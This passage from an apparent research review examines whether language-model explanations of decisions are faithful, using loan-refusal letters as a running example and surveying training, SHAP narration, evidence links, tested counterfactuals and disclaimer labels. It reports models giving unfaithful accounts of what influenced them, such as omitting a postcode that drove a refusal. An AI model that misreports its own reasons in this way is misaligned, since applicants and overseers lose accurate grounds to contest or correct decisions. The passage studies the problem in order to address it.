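Training seems to improve faithfulness for the kinds of influence it targets, but whether it helps with other kinds is much less clear. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.178 on inserted opinions, and training on opinions did not help it with random words. Qwen showed no comparable transfer. The method that Karvonen and colleagues cite had the same weakness, improving far more on planted hints than on ordinary questions. A bank could therefore train its model to admit when planted words influenced a decision and still get letters that don't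 mention the postcode when it did.

Neither study tested its explanations on people.

### Putting a measurement into words

A bank can also measure what influenced the decision with a separate method, such as SHAP, instead of asking the model for its reasons. A language model then turns the scores into a letter. Van den Bulck and colleagues produced their letters about loans, jobs and education this way. Each letter had to explain the three most influential facts, and the table shows how accurately the five models did so.

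| Model | Values stated correctly | Direction of the effect | Order of importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

These rates are per fact, and each letter has three facts. With GPT-4.1, between 6% and 17% of letters would contain at least one wrong direction, depending on how much the errors cluster in the same letters.

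The letters also tend to go wrong where the classifier behaves unexpectedly. In the German credit data, some facts that sound bad, such as having no current account or a credit history labelled "critical", counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. Readers most need an accurate letter in these cases, because they would not guess the truth themselves.

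A strict prompt doesn't prevent this. For a credit system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a language model the applicant's profile, the predicted risk and short lists of important features, including the four strongest factors with their directions. They told it to write two or three plain sentences and avoid numbers. In the one case they audited, the model reversed the direction of three of the four factors. One case from a very small model (2.7 billion parameters) is little evidence of how often this happens.

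Their measurements of the scores are more worrying. When they ran SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, on the same system, the two mostly agreed on the ten most important features (an overlap of 80%) but only weakly on how to rank them. A letter can therefore repeat the SHAP scores perfectly and still name the wrong main reason. That could matter a good deal under American credit law, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons. The direction of some effects also varied between applicants. Income raised the predicted risk about as often as it lowered it, so a model that relies on common sense about income will be wrong for about half the applicants.

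The big advantage of this approach is that the letter can be compared with a table of scores, whereas a self-explanation has no such table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts the rank, direction and value of each fact from the draft and compares them with the SHAP table, another writes corrections, and the narrating model revises its text. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), a second language model accepts the draft or sends it back. These checks can also fail. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked their own extraction step by hand and found it completely right for 94 letters out of 100. For a short letter, it may be safer to have an ordinary program fill in fixed sentences from the table ("Your time in your present job counted against you"), though the prose will be stiffer.

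Narrating a measurement and then checking the text can make a letter faithful to the measurement, but it is less clear that this helps anyone decide. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite earlier work in which lay people and experts preferred written narratives to raw scores and understood them better, but those findings don't show whether the narratives improved their decisions.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether narratives helped readers make decisions, using a kind of narrative that had scored 4 or more out of 5 for quality. The narratives explained forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. In one task, readers estimated how far off a forecast was by choosing from four ranges. Those who had the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's error statistics were right 41.7% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those who also had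 the narrative. The difference is well within chance, and the data don't rule out a modest benefit. Accuracy did not improve in any of the other four tasks. Readers' confidence rose, apparently because they had more text, regardless of what it said. The narratives also made readers less likely to notice when forecasts rested on abnormal data.

But the readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same models that wrote the narratives. A language model can read a SHAP table without help, so it has less to gain from a narrative than an applicant does. The result is mainly a good reason to run the same tests on people.

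### Showing the evidence beside the claim

Links to evidence can help a reader judge an answer, but they don't make the explanation more faithful, because a source can show that a statement is true but not that it influenced the model. Suppose the bank's software shows each reason next to the line of the file and the rule it rests on. For the loan with repayments of €500, the loan officer would see "income too low" beside an income of €2,000 and a rule limiting repayments to one third of income, and would probably notice that the loan is within the limit. For the loan with repayments of €800, everything on the screen would support the refusal, and she would have no reason to think of the postcode.

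Of the remedies covered here, providing sources has the best support from experiments with people. In the study by Kim and colleagues, sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), concludes from that study that cues that make an answer easier to check work differently from cues that make it look more authoritative. A citation can do either, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites work in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support. Most people in the study by Kim and colleagues never opened a source, and Sun argues that showing the evidence itself next to the output would remove the effort of clicking.

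PaperTrail, the software with claim-by-claim evidence, takes this idea furthest. Because it extracts the papers' claims in advance, it can flag both claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. The flags for omissions are valuable because checking an answer line by line doesn't reveal what is missing from it.

In the trial by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, PaperTrail lowered researchers' trust in the model but didn't lead them to edit its text more. They also rated PaperTrail significantly less usable than ordinary citations. The study doesn't show whether the edited texts were more accurate, so it leaves open whether anyone's judgement improved.

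The flags also depend on a language model that makes mistakes. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the extraction step, it found 88% of the claims that people had marked in scientific texts and 62% of those in a second set, which another language model had compiled. A researcher who sees a few false alarms may stop looking at the flags.

### Testing a counterfactual before sending it

The counterfactuals a model writes about its own decisions often fail when tested, so the bank can test them first and send applicants only those that work. For example, if the model writes "we would have approved the loan with an income of €2,800", a program submits the file with that income twenty times, and the sentence goes into the letter only if the model approves the loan in those runs.

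This makes the letter more accurate without making the model any better at explaining itself. The scores from Doi and colleagues give an idea of how much computation it takes. After training, their larger model wrote a working counterfactual for 59.5% of tweets but only 19.2% of sentence pairs. If the bank's model succeeded 19% of the time, the bank would need about five proposals per letter on average, or 100 runs at 20 runs per proposal. That is practical for a loan, though perhaps not for every answer from a busy chatbot.

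Failed proposals are useful too. For the €500 loan, the model would probably propose a higher income, then a longer time in the job, and neither would produce an approval. If no sensible change works, an employee should review the file before the bank sends any letter. The bank could easily miss such a file if it let the model keep proposing changes until one passed, because the first to work might be trivial or useless to the applicant, such as a change of age.

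A tested counterfactual is known to hold only for the version of the model that the bank tested. The applicant may need six months to raise her income, and by then the bank may have replaced the model. The letter should say when the bank ran the test, or the bank should promise to honour the result for a fixed time. A tested counterfactual is probably the most useful thing an applicant could receive, because she would know what to do next. But the tests behind it measured what models answer, and do not show whether people who get such a letter make better choices.

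### Labelling the text as an argument

The easiest remedy is a label such as "These are arguments for the answer, not a record of how the system reached it." This follows from the proposal to read self-explanations as arguments, and Sarkar wanted chatbots to say something similar. Most of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed took ChatGPT's explanations for more or less faithful accounts, a misunderstanding the label would correct.

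The closest experimental evidence on such a label concerns warnings about relying on an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with a model's advice. It compared a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues, who seem to be summarising the same experiment, report that simple disclaimers can work. They also report that the other two methods reduced overreliance but often took people longer and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. A label saying that a model's reasons are not a record of how it reached its answer is different from a warning not to rely on the answer, so the label's effect remains a guess. People may well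 stop reading it once they have seen it many times.

A label also uses up some of the word limit, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's statements about race and gender did in the letters to law school applicants. A label placed outside the model's text wouldn't count towards the limit.

The label is a small burden for a doctor or a loan officer, and it directs them to the right question, whether the argument holds up. A stronger version withholds the model's answer and shows only the arguments, as Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest for medicine. The label is accurate but almost useless to a refused applicant who asked why the bank turned her down. A letter that lists arguments for the refusal, with a warning that they may not be the real reasons, doesn't answer her question. It would not meet the bank's duty under the GDPR or Regulation B either.
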